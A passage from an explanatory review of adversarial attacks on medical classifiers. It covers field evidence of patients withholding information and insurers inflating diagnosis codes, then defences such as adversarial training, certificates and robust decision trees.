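| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, a neck disorder |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

All three replacements change the first three digits of the ICD-9 code, which identify the general condition. The categories come from the Clinical Classifications Software, which groups related ICD-9 codes. One category covers both back and neck problems, which a doctor would treat as different complaints. The replacement for alcohol abuse changes the patient's current state as well as the diagnosis. It also contradicts the rest of the history, because the third and fourth visits still list alcohol abuse.

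*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam et al., 2024) shows that closely related codes can exclude each other. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes have neighbouring codes, as do open and closed fractures of the neck of the femur, but each pair describes different conditions. The attack can add, remove or replace codes, and it accepts a related code only if that code and the original occur together often enough in real records. This helps to prevent contradictions when the attacker adds a code. However, codes that often occur together aren't necessarily interchangeable, since they may describe different complications of the same disease.

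SurvAttack also uses a neural network to convert the original and altered histories into lists of numbers, and requires their similarity to be at least 0.90, where identical histories score 1. It sets no fixed limit on the number of changes. It added a diagnosis of heart attack more often than any other, in 12.4 per cent of its attacks. A clinician would hardly consider that a minor edit, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that an altered history describes the same patient.

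Neither test shows whether the new codes are true. A false diagnosis can belong to the right category, fit the patient's other conditions and pass the similarity check. Blinded clinicians could compare altered histories with real ones, but they would only be judging whether the histories are plausible.

### Who could make the changes

Patients could rarely carry out these attacks. They can influence which code a doctor chooses by not mentioning a symptom, but they can't replace codes from visits three years ago or adjust hourly sodium readings in an intensive-care unit. They have more control over data from devices they wear, such as glucose monitors.

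A clinic can choose the codes on its own claims before submitting them, but changing other providers' entries would require write access to the database. Control over its own codes could still be enough to change a prediction, because recent entries often matter most. SurvAttack mainly targeted the last visit, and the intensive-care attack mainly targeted the last hours. A realistic test would let the attacker change only one provider's latest claim, and would report how often the patient appeared healthier separately from how often the patient appeared sicker. A provider would often want the patient to look sicker, as in upcoding.

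MedAttacker uses claims data, but the models it attacks predict disease, not whether a claim deserves payment. Its results therefore don't show how easily a biller could find a combination of codes that an insurer's model would approve, the scenario Finlayson and colleagues forecast.

### Later attacks and newer models

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested SurvAttack on models that predict how long it will be before patients develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Their data covered 77,809 patients with an average of 66 codes each. They measured performance with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. As with the AUC, random guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every pair in the wrong order scores 0. Four models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 before the attack and between 0.06 and 0.08 after it.

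This collapse required a very powerful attacker. The attack altered the records of 3,549 patients and used their true outcomes to decide which way to shift each prediction. It shortened the predicted time for the 2,984 patients with no recorded kidney injury and lengthened it for many of the 565 who had one. When the team used only those 565 patients, two of the models' scores fell from about 0.55 to 0.46 and 0.41, while the other two still fell to about 0.06. The results show that all four models depend on codes an attacker can exploit, but they do not show how far one patient could move up a waiting list.

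SurvAttack, from December 2024, appears to be the latest published attack on models that use coded patient histories, although researchers have since studied newer models. *Analysis of heart failure patient trajectories using sequence modeling* (2025) compares six models, including transformers and the newer Mamba design, on data from 42,820 Swedish patients. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) examines how well large pretrained models transfer between hospitals. Both papers study predictive performance, but the attacks on TabNet showed that a model that predicts well can still be vulnerable to attack.

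MedAttacker's comparison is still the best evidence on architecture, but its results are mixed. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against SAnD on heart failure and dementia. On kidney disease, however, it succeeded more often against SAnD than against RETAIN. Supporting the recommendation would also require each model's original accuracy, since a model that classified every patient as negative would be 75 per cent accurate on these data even though no attack could change its predictions.

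Recent work on intensive-care data mostly does not test coded histories. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) includes a mortality model with 153 inputs, covering demographics, vital signs and drugs. For each drug, the inputs record whether the patient received it, the rate and the amount, so changing one can contradict the others. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests sensitivity rather than evasion, by adding random noise to creatinine at every time step and measuring how much a model's treatment recommendations change.

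Running standard attacks has become much easier. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents patient data, a model trained to predict either breast cancer or death in intensive care, and written instructions for four tests, including FGSM and a boundary attack. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively, while GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 for $27. The agents only implemented attacks from pseudocode, so a hospital would still need to specify which entries an attacker could realistically change.

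## Field evidence: how patients and providers alter health information

People alter the kinds of information that health classifiers use. Patients withhold habits and symptoms, and insurers and hospitals record more diagnoses when doing so brings in more money. Field researchers seldom have the true record for comparison, so it is harder for them to establish how often this happens and how far the records depart from the truth. They therefore use indirect methods, such as asking people what they have hidden, varying whether answers can be traced to the person who gave them, checking answers against other records, or comparing how two payment systems describe similar patients.

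### What patients keep from clinicians

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" any of seven things. They recruited 2,011 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and 2,499 aged 50 or over through a web panel. The Mechanical Turk respondents were 36 on average, and 81.1 per cent of them had withheld at least one of the seven things, compared with 61.4 per cent of the older sample.

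These totals overstate the problem for a classifier, because the two things people most often withheld, that they disagreed with a recommendation and that they hadn't understood an instruction, are unlikely to be features in a risk model. The other five are closer to the items on a health questionnaire.

| Withheld from a clinician at least once | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Having an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
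| Not taking a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Not exercising | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Taking a particular medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Taking someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The survey asked whether patients had ever hidden information, so its figures cover a lifetime of appointments. If every patient had a 1-in-170 chance of hiding a lack of exercise at each visit, 21 per cent would have done so at least once in 40 visits. The survey would give the same result if 21 per cent of patients hid it every time and the rest never did, but a model would receive false answers far more often from this second population. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the frequency nor the extent of concealment, so someone who hid a few missed tablets counts the same as someone who hid never having taken any.

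Staying silent in a consultation is also different from ticking the wrong box, although the resulting record may be the same if the software treats a missing entry as a "no". When a form requires an answer, the patient has to choose between admitting and lying, and some people who would avoid the subject with a doctor may not be willing to lie about it. Some patients also stay silent without meaning to conceal anything. Levy and colleagues cite a review in which between 20 and 77 per cent of cancer patients, depending on the study, hadn't told their clinicians about using complementary medicine. One common reason was that nobody had asked.

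The reasons people gave were mostly social. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which younger respondents chose 81.8 per cent of the time and older respondents 64.1 per cent. Embarrassment came third, at 60.9 and 49.9 per cent. About a third of the time, people didn't want the information in their medical record, which is the reason closest to a worry about its later use. None of the 13 reasons in the published results concerns insurance or money, and the surveys asked only about clinicians, so they can't show what an insurance applicant would hide. Patients who conceal a bad diet from a doctor make themselves look healthier, but they are trying to influence the doctor. They may not know that a model will use the answer, and they might well benefit from an accurate prediction.

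People in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. Each step up a five-point scale from poor to excellent health was associated with 13 per cent lower odds of concealment in the younger sample and 20 per cent lower odds in the older one. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, a follow-up on people in potentially life-threatening situations, found a similar relationship in one of its two samples. Sick people see clinicians more often and so have more chances to withhold something, which may explain part of the pattern. A modeller can't treat concealment as random noise if it is more common among people whose true class is "high risk".

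Levy and colleagues think their survey figures are too low, because people who hide things from doctors may also underreport doing so in a survey. That is plausible, but the paid online volunteers they surveyed could hide either more or less than ordinary patients do.

### Named and anonymous forms

Researchers can detect concealment without asking anyone to admit to it by giving two similar groups the same questions and letting only one group answer anonymously. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, did this with 611 British military personnel in Iraq in early 2009. They handed out two versions of a questionnaire alternately. One version, completed by 315 people, asked for no identifying information, and the other, completed by 296, asked for their name, date of birth, service number and address.

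Both versions contained a checklist for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), on which a score of 50 or more counted as a probable case.

| Checklist score | Anonymous form | Named form |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| 30–39 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| 40–49 (sub-threshold) | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 50 or more (probable PTSD) | 4.8% | 1.7% |

If the anonymous answers are honest, the named form missed about two-thirds of probable cases. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on 15 probable cases in the anonymous group and five in the named group. The odds of a probable case were 3.08 times as high on the anonymous form (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 8.61). Rates of common mental disorder symptoms were 22.9 per cent on the anonymous form and 18.1 per cent on the named form, a difference that chance could explain.

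Fear and colleagues find it puzzling that anonymity mattered for PTSD but not clearly for the other condition. They suggest that military personnel may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. They think it less likely that people exaggerated on the anonymous form, because nobody could gain by it.

Named forms had fewer scores in the forties than anonymous ones and more in the lowest band, so soldiers seem to have played down their symptoms generally, rather than just enough to get below the cut-off of 50. If they had made the smallest change needed, named forms would have had more scores in the forties than anonymous ones. The evidence is thin, since only seven people with named forms and 18 with anonymous ones scored in that range. The soldiers also had no reason to aim for a score just below 50, because the team had promised not to refer anyone for care or report individual answers to commanders.

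That promise makes the experiment a mild test, because answers in routine screening can lead to a referral, which gives people a stronger motive to conceal. Fear and colleagues cite American research finding that the US military's routine post-deployment questionnaire, which isn't anonymous, misses most soldiers with mental health problems. They also warn that the same odds ratio would mean more missed cases where PTSD is more common. If 16 per cent of a force would report probable PTSD anonymously, an odds ratio of 3.08 implies that only 5.8 per cent would do so on a named form. Screening would then miss about ten people in a hundred, compared with three in the British sample.

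Linking each answer to a medical record can identify which individuals gave false answers, which comparing groups can't do. In *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, Nevin (2009) studied 15,195 American service members who deployed to Afghanistan in 2007. Before leaving, they had to complete a questionnaire that the military uses to assess fitness for deployment, so an honest answer could affect whether they were judged fit. Nevin concluded that the questionnaire had low validity for identifying people with a recent mental health diagnosis. A mismatch between an answer and a record isn't always a lie, because patients don't always know what a clinician has recorded and the recorded diagnosis can be wrong.

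### The price of a diagnosis

The best evidence on diagnosis codes comes from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide (fee-for-service). In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each person enrolled, set higher for people with higher risk scores, which are based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. About 34.9 million people were in Medicare Advantage plans in 2025.

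*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example of how a diagnosis raises an insurer's payment. In 2022, an insurer would have received $8,010 for the year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, of which $6,726 was for his demographic details and $1,284 for the diabetes. A diagnosis of vascular disease would have added $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The average addition for the 20 most common conditions in the payment formula is about $3,400.

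The formula is a linear model with public weights, so an insurer has white-box access to it. It produces a payment instead of a class, so it isn't strictly a classifier, and an insurer doesn't have to search for a small change that crosses a threshold. Each new condition that has a weight in the formula raises the payment. Many diagnoses have no weight, and a second code for a condition already recorded, or for a milder form of it, adds nothing. In the terms that Kireev and colleagues use, the gain grows with each new weighted condition, so an insurer has a financial reason to keep looking for more until the cost of finding another, or the risk it carries, outweighs the extra payment.

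Doctors and hospitals enter most of the codes here, but the insurer profits. This supports Slee's objection that the warning by Finlayson and colleagues paid too little attention to insurers. Insurers also look for diagnoses themselves. They arrange health risk assessments, check-ups that can reveal unrecorded conditions, and review patients' charts for diagnoses that never appeared on a claim. MedPAC notes that fee-for-service Medicare lacks these tools or uses them less.

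### Separating coding from health

If people in private Medicare plans have higher risk scores than people in traditional Medicare, they may have more diagnoses recorded for the same illnesses, or they may be sicker. Comparing the two groups' average scores can't distinguish these explanations, because people choose which kind of Medicare to join.

One solution is to track the average risk score of a whole market. Suppose a county's average is 1.00 when everyone is in traditional Medicare. Moving people to private plans doesn't change the county's health, so the average should stay at 1.00 whether the healthy or the sick move. But if private plans report scores 10 per cent higher for the same illnesses, the average will rise to about 1.02 when a fifth of people have moved and to about 1.04 when two-fifths have. So an average that rises with the share of people in private plans is a sign of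 different coding, provided the county's health isn't also getting worse.

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) provides the best-known estimate, finding that enrollees in private Medicare plans generate risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would under fee-for-service. Because the estimate compares what the same people's scores would be under the two payment systems, the gap can be attributed to differences in recording rather than health.

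*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* instead uses death rates, which an insurer can't improve by choosing codes. If a plan's members look very ill on paper but die no more often than healthier people elsewhere, the plan's records probably exaggerate their illness relative to other plans' records. By this estimate, coding inflated risk scores by an average of 8.4 per cent in 2014, with a range of 1.1 to 22.2 per cent among the 20 largest contracts. Coding intensity was higher in large plans, older plans and plans owned by health-care providers.

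MedPAC uses a simpler method. It assumes that people of the same age, sex, institutional status and eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) are equally ill on average in private plans and in fee-for-service, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. This overstates coding intensity if private plans attract the sicker people in each group, and understates it if they attract the healthier ones. MedPAC estimates that scores in private plans were about 14 per cent higher than those of similar fee-for-service patients in 2024.

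For 2026 it projects a gap of about 10 per cent, mainly because Medicare has finished phasing in a revised formula that reduces the effect of coding differences. By law, Medicare cuts all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent to offset these differences. The scores are still about 4 per cent too high after that cut, at a projected cost of $22 billion that year.

Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry advocacy group, disputes this, arguing that MedPAC overstates coding intensity. It cites a report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024, with no change in the programme. The USC Schaeffer Center, a university health-policy institute, describes the insurers' case as an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings. Much of the argument concerns the total overpayment, which MedPAC puts at $76 billion for 2026. Of this, $57 billion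 comes from selection, in which private plans enrol people who cost less than their scores predict. This can happen without anyone altering a record.

Other methods of estimating the effect of coding alone give similar or higher figures. MedPAC cites Kronick and colleagues (2025), who estimated a gap of 10.1 per cent in 2016 and 17.4 per cent in 2021. It also cites Jacobs and Layton (2025), who studied people switching to private plans and estimated a gap of 18.6 per cent for 2021. The direction of the gap is consistent across these estimates, but its size is uncertain.

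A few extra codes can produce an average gap of this size. If an enrollee's recorded conditions and demographic details are worth $10,000 a year, a 10 per cent higher score brings in another $1,000. At $3,400 per condition, one extra condition for every three or four such enrollees is enough to produce that average increase. Insurers vary widely in how much they do this. In 2024, 16 per cent of enrollees were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than Medicare's across-the-board cut lowers them, while eight organisations had scores more than 20 per cent above fee-for-service levels.

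### Fuller records or false ones

None of these methods can distinguish a false diagnosis from a true one that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out. MedPAC lists both more complete documentation and fraud among the causes of higher scores, and says they often cannot be separated with the available data. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has. Under-recording in traditional Medicare therefore probably explains some of the gap, and the fuller record may be more accurate.

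But an accurate record can still produce an overpayment, because Medicare estimates its formula from fee-for-service patients, whose conditions may go unrecorded. In a hypothetical group of 100 such patients, ten have vascular disease, which adds $3,000 a year to the cost of treating each of them, but doctors record it for only five. The other five add $15,000 to the cost of treating the 95 patients without the code, or about $158 per patient. The formula therefore predicts the right cost for patients with the code, but for those without it, the prediction is about $158 too high for each of the 90 without the disease and $2,842 too low for each of the five with it.

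Suppose a private insurer enrols 100 similar people and correctly records all ten cases. Medicare pays the right amount for those ten and $158 too much for each of the other 90, an overpayment of about $14,200. This happens even though every code is accurate, because the model was built on less complete records than the insurer's.

Coding intensity therefore measures how much payment rules influence records. It sets an upper limit on how much of the record is false, but only if fee-for-service records contain no false codes. The range of 1.1 to 22.2 per cent between large contracts shows that insurers have a great deal of discretion, but organisations differ in thoroughness as well as honesty. An auditor would have to check individual diagnoses against the clinical evidence to distinguish thorough coding from dishonest coding.

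Whether there is pressure to report more diagnoses or fewer also depends on who pays. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association complains that some insurers use automated tools to pay only part of a claim, a practice known as downcoding, and often reverse the decision when a hospital appeals. It adds that many of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when Medicare is paying them. The association represents hospitals, which lose money from downcoding, but the conflict it describes follows from insurers' incentives. An insurer gains when its own claims to the government list more diagnoses and when hospitals' claims to the insurer list fewer.

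Doctors may have another motive, which is to help their patients. Slee points to a survey article by the American Medical Association about physicians who manipulate reimbursement rules for this reason. It describes doctors who feel trapped between a duty to act for the patient and a contract that requires them to follow the insurer's coverage rules.

### Software that writes the record

AI tools now help produce some of these records. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes AI scribes that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, and coding tools that suggest or assign the codes for the claim. It cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026. These tools could raise spending if they record more diagnoses and services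 than people did. GAO calls the overall effect uncertain and says that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy.

Several analyses from 2026 associate AI scribes with more intensive coding. The analytics company Trilliant Health studied outpatient billing at six health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. In an interview with Healthcare Innovation, *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, one of the company's researchers says that coding intensity rose at all six. Asked whether the increases coincided with adoption, the researcher replied that the systems had adopted scribes at different times and that the aim was to get a "broad signal".

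The scribes arrived at the six systems on different dates, so the timing of each rise in coding could provide a better test than the fact that all six rose. If coding at each system jumped soon after its own scribes arrived, the scribes would be a likely cause. A rise at all six in the same months would suggest a common cause, such as a change in billing rules.

Insurers have also reported increases in hospital coding. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of tens of thousands of maternity cases by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. More of the cases carried a code for acute anaemia after heavy bleeding, a serious condition that usually requires a transfusion, but many patients with the code had received neither a transfusion nor other appropriate treatment. The claims alone don't show whether such a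 diagnosis was false or described a real but mild case that a doctor would once have left out.

HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, a summary on a website for medical coders, reports that the association's data partner also examined hospital claims for about 62 million members between April 2022 and March 2025. The partner attributed 1.8 percentage points of a 9 per cent rise in hospital costs per member, about a fifth, to coding. The growth in complex cases was concentrated in 10 per cent of hospitals. A general decline in patients' health is unlikely to be concentrated in so few hospitals, so a change in those hospitals' practices is a better explanation, but that doesn't show that AI was the cause.

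The counterargument is that the software corrects previously incomplete records. A physician writing for HLTH (2026) argues that doctors have long under-recorded conditions they were already treating, and that notes made during a visit are more reliable than a later search through the chart. The physician also concedes that most doctors don't see the final codes. This complicates the idea of an attacker, because a billing claim may describe a patient as sicker than before without any doctor deciding that it should.

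AI scribes also leave things out. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) summarises a pilot in which 31 physicians drafted 7,545 notes with a scribe. Among the 356 notes that reviewers checked, accidental omissions were the most common error, at 18 per cent. This is evidence against the suspicion that scribes mainly invent illnesses, but the pilot compared notes with consultations, whereas coding intensity compares claims with earlier claims. A scribe could miss some conditions and still record more than a hurried doctor used to. Reviewers could use recordings of the consultations to check which diagnoses the patient and doctor discussed, but GAO notes that some tools don't keep the recordings.

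### Signs of an optimised attack

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge attacks had yet to be found in health care. The surveys and payment studies described here cannot test this claim, because they do not record whether anyone submitted altered versions of a record to a deployed classifier and watched the result. They would have missed such attacks even if the attacks were common. The studies do show that people have motives to alter health information and that they alter it in predictable directions. A search for the smallest change that defeats a particular model would leave different evidence.

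Some evidence of attacks on health models would be in the logs of the organisations that run them. An insurer might see repeated claims for the same visit with one code changed each time, or an unusual number of claims scoring just inside the approval limit. Neither would be conclusive, since honest billers also correct and resubmit rejected claims. Slee objects to counting any attempt to influence a model's output as an attack, because that definition would include anyone who writes an appealing CV. Under that definition, attacks on health models would be routine.

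An optimised attack can cause more wrong predictions than ordinary misreporting. Suppose a model correctly flags 1,000 people who don't exercise, and a false claim to exercise would clear 300 of them. A laboratory study that altered every record would report an attack success rate of 30 per cent. If instead a fifth of the 1,000 make the false claim out of embarrassment, and they are no closer to the threshold than anyone else, about 60 of these 200 escape the flag. If the model's operator let people see their result and change their answers before submitting them, the 300 could find out that changing one answer was enough, and the number escaping could rise from 60 towards 300 even if embarrassment stayed the same.

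## Defence experiments: changing the model or screening its inputs

Someone who runs a health classifier can train it so that false answers have less effect, or check each record for signs of alteration before the model scores it. The main experiments use financial and intensive-care data, so the methods apply better to health questionnaires than the numerical results do.

### Training on altered records

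Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, such as the weights of a linear score, to make its average loss on the training records as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has altered each record in the most damaging way the budget allows. If θ stands for the parameters and c(x, x′) for the cost of changing record x into x′, the training problem is:

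min over θ of the average, across all records (x, y), of [ max of L(fθ(x′), y) over every x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

A single training step on Person A from the invented risk score shows the effect. Suppose A has the disease, so y = 1. With the usual loss for this kind of model, each step changes a weight by (step size) × (y − p) × (the feature's value), where p is the predicted probability. With a step size of 0.1, training on A's true record raises the weight of hypertension by 0.1 × (1 − 0.54) × 1, or 0.046. If A may change one answer, the most damaging lie is to deny hypertension. The probability then falls to 0.32 and the feature's value to 0, so hypertension's weight doesn't change, while the weight of poor self-rated health rises by 0.068. If the attack alters only ill people's records, training on healthy people with hypertension still lowers hypertension's weight. Eventually, lying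 about self-rated health becomes more damaging, and training starts to limit that weight instead.

Because the label y stays the same throughout, a model trained on thousands of falsely lowered blood pressures learns to give low readings less weight, including those of patients whose treatment has worked.

Kireev and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against attackers with a cost budget. They trained neural networks to detect fraudulent card payments and to predict which home-loan applicants would default. Their attack searches through permitted values and can take seconds per record, which is too slow for training. At one second per record, a single pass over 600,000 records would take a week, and the payment model needed 400 passes.

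They therefore let the simulated attacker submit fractional answers during training, with half a change of category costing half as much as a whole one. The set of altered records then includes some impossible ones, but it still includes every real one within the budget, and PGD can search it quickly. One round of training has three steps:

1. Take a batch of 2,048 records.
2. Run PGD for 20 steps on each record, bringing it back to the nearest affordable point whenever the total cost of the change exceeds the budget.
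3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered records, using the original labels.

The next round needs newly altered records, because the old ones exploited a model that has since changed.

### Training compared with leaving features out

Kireev and colleagues compared their training method with a cruder defence, a model that receives zeros in place of every feature the attacker can change. An attacker within the assumed limits cannot alter this model's predictions, so its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy.

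| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (bot or human) | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training is worthwhile only if the resulting model is more accurate than one that leaves out the features an attacker can change, and harder to fool than one that uses every feature. On the Twitter data, no model could have met both conditions, so the team didn't try adversarial training. On the home loan data, an attacker could change 28 of the 33 features, and the model without those 28 was only slightly better than guessing.

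The defence worked on both payments and loans when the attacker's budget matched the one used in training. Attackers profited only by spending more than that. But when the team trained the payment model against a budget of $30, its accuracy fell so far that leaving the features out was the better choice. Accuracy fell because $30 was enough to change the type of device ($0.10), the email domain ($0.20) and the type of card ($20), so the model had to ignore all three features to resist the attacker, just as if they had been left out.

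The team also trained models with a separate budget for each record, equal to the attacker's gain from it minus the profit they demanded. On the home loans, this reduced the attack success rate by 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy, even when the defender guarded only against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit. Training with one fixed budget did little against profit-seeking attackers on the same data, and at one setting increased their profit.

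These results depend on knowing the attacker's aims, costs, budget and gains, which the defender has to estimate. Kireev and colleagues name this as their main limitation. In a further test, they also let attackers change the size of the payment, and stronger training no longer steadily improved protection.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2023) reports a similar trade-off, also on fraud data. The training prevented performance drops of about 30 per cent under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7 per cent when there was no attack.

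When a defender is deciding whether to drop features, the frequency of attacks matters as much as their success rate. Leaving out the three payment features lowers accuracy by seven percentage points. If all errors are equally serious, dropping the features helps only when attackers would otherwise turn more than seven correct predictions per 100 records into errors. If few people lie on a health questionnaire, a classifier could therefore make fewer errors with a question about smoking than without it, even if every smoker who lied would escape the flag.

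### Models that learn from examples in their input

Developers train a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, on a large collection of artificial tables. A hospital then gives it up to 10,000 of its own labelled records, known as the context, together with a new patient's record. The model predicts the new patient's class without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, the researchers tested both models on the intensive-care data that Simonetto and colleagues had used, with the same two-stage attack. They also tried two defences. One was to adjust the network's weights by adversarial training. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and alters the context:

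1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Treat the records in one part as new patients and attack them, using the other four parts as the context.
3. Put the altered records back in place of the originals, with their true labels.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, then divide the context differently and start again, for up to 20 passes.

Each attack starts from the patient's original record, so the changes don't accumulate. A model given examples of altered records with their correct answers should classify similar records correctly.

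The table gives the percentage of deaths that each model identified. The foundation models use altered contexts as their defence, and the other five networks use ordinary adversarial training.

| Model | Undefended, before attack | Undefended, after attack | Defended, before attack | Defended, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 70.7 | 30.8 | 70.7 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 30.5 | 76.2 | 54.7 |
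| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 46.0 | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 52.3 |
| STG | 77.6 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 45.1 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 5.5 | 98.4 | 58.5 |

Altering the context helped both foundation models considerably, but adjusting their weights with the same attack raised the figures after attack only to 31.1 per cent for TabPFN and 32.2 per cent for TabICL. A defended foundation model was still easier to fool than an undefended RLN. Adversarial training also made STG worse in every respect, so a hospital can't assume it will help its own model.

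The percentage of deaths identified can be misleading, because a model that predicted death for everyone would score 100 per cent and no attack could lower that. TabNet's rise from 79.7 to 98.4 per cent after training may partly reflect a shift towards predicting death more often. For TabICL, the altered context raised false alarms from about 2.1 to 2.4 per correctly predicted death, a modest increase that the table doesn't show.

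The attack used to prepare the context also made a large difference. On phishing-website data, the researchers prepared TabPFN's context with only the first, gradient-based stage of the attack. Under that stage alone, the model then identified 94.7 per cent of phishing sites, up from 47.6 per cent without the defence. Under the full attack, the share rose only from 25.2 to 25.9 per cent.

### When a failed attack means little

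A model can also resist direct attacks because its gradient is a poor guide to which changes will fool it. Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, attacked TabPFN and a logistic regression on breast cancer records, using PGD with 20 steps and ten random starts. With changes of up to 0.25 per feature, the attack fooled TabPFN on 12 of 142 test records and the logistic regression on 39, which suggests that TabPFN is much safer.

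Scholten then gave TabPFN the 39 records that had fooled the logistic regression, and about 37 of them fooled TabPFN too. With a budget of 1, the direct attack on TabPFN succeeded on 56 records, while about 129 of the records that had fooled the logistic regression also fooled TabPFN. PGD had therefore missed changes within the budget that would have fooled TabPFN.

This pattern was equally clear on a dataset of spam emails but weaker on some others, so a logistic regression won't always expose a more complex model's weaknesses. It is still an easy test to run for anyone who thinks a health model is robust. Scholten concludes that an attack can give only an upper limit on robustness.

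### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change within the budget can flip a prediction. For a linear score, the proof takes only addition. Suppose a person's log-odds are s, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the amounts by which each false answer would lower them, from largest to smallest. The flag is safe against any k changed answers if:

s > d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ

Person B has log-odds of 1.04. If the clinic verifies age and BMI, B can lower the log-odds by 0.9 by denying hypertension and by 0.7 by denying poor health. Either false answer alone leaves B flagged, but both together lower the log-odds by 1.6, which is enough to remove the flag.

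Certified accuracy is the share of records that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 people correctly, and 300 of those predictions have certificates against one false answer. Robust accuracy is then at least 30 per cent. If an attack that changes one answer per record makes the model misclassify 350 of those 800 people, robust accuracy is at most 45 per cent. A better proof or a better attack would narrow this range.

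In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on another, so simple addition no longer gives the exact worst case. A defender can still calculate a limit that the score can't fall below. In the earlier invented example, the score is 0.5 + 0.5u + 0.1v + 0.6uv, and u and v both start at 0. If each can move by up to 0.5, the last three terms can't fall below −0.25, −0.05 and −0.15. The score therefore can't fall below 0.05, which gives the positive prediction a certificate.

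If each may move by 0.55, the same calculation gives a limit of −0.01 and no certificate. Yet no attack would work, because the lowest score anyone could reach is 0.10. The calculation is too pessimistic because it takes v as −0.55 in one term and +0.55 in another. Exact methods avoid this by treating the model and its budget as one optimisation problem, but Scholten notes that they are generally too slow for large or complicated models.

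A certificate covers only the changes within its budget and doesn't show that the prediction is right. A flag that no single false answer can remove may still be a false alarm, and correcting one wrong answer wouldn't remove it either.

### Robust decision trees

Decision trees also need protection, but they require a different form of training because they have no useful gradient. In the intensive-care tests, the attack reduced the share of deaths identified by a standard boosted-tree model from 80.4 to 35.7 per cent, and the share identified by a random forest from 49.3 to 11.0 per cent.

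Ordinary training selects each split in a decision tree to separate the training records as well as possible, while robust training also assumes that people with values near the split may cross it. Suppose a clinic wants to flag ill patients by BMI, and patients may understate theirs by up to one unit. A split at 30 classifies 90 of 100 people correctly, but 20 of those are ill patients with a BMI between 30 and 31, who could avoid being flagged by understating it. A split at 33 classifies 86 people correctly, and only four of those are ill patients who could avoid being flagged this way. Ordinary training would choose 30, but robust training would choose 33 because 82 predictions would remain correct in the worst case, compared with 70 for the split at 30.

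The guarantee comes from finding which leaves a record can reach. In the invented model with three trees, Person A had a BMI of 31 and a score of 0.6. Suppose the clinic verifies age and hypertension, and A can understate BMI by only half a unit. A then stays above the split at 30 and reaches the same leaves, so the flag is guaranteed to stay. If A can understate BMI by two units, the score can fall to −0.3, so the flag can't be guaranteed.

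For larger models, a defender can add up the lowest value that each tree could contribute and check whether the total still exceeds the threshold. This is safe but sometimes too cautious, because the lowest values may require incompatible inputs, such as a BMI below 30 for one tree and above 32 for another.

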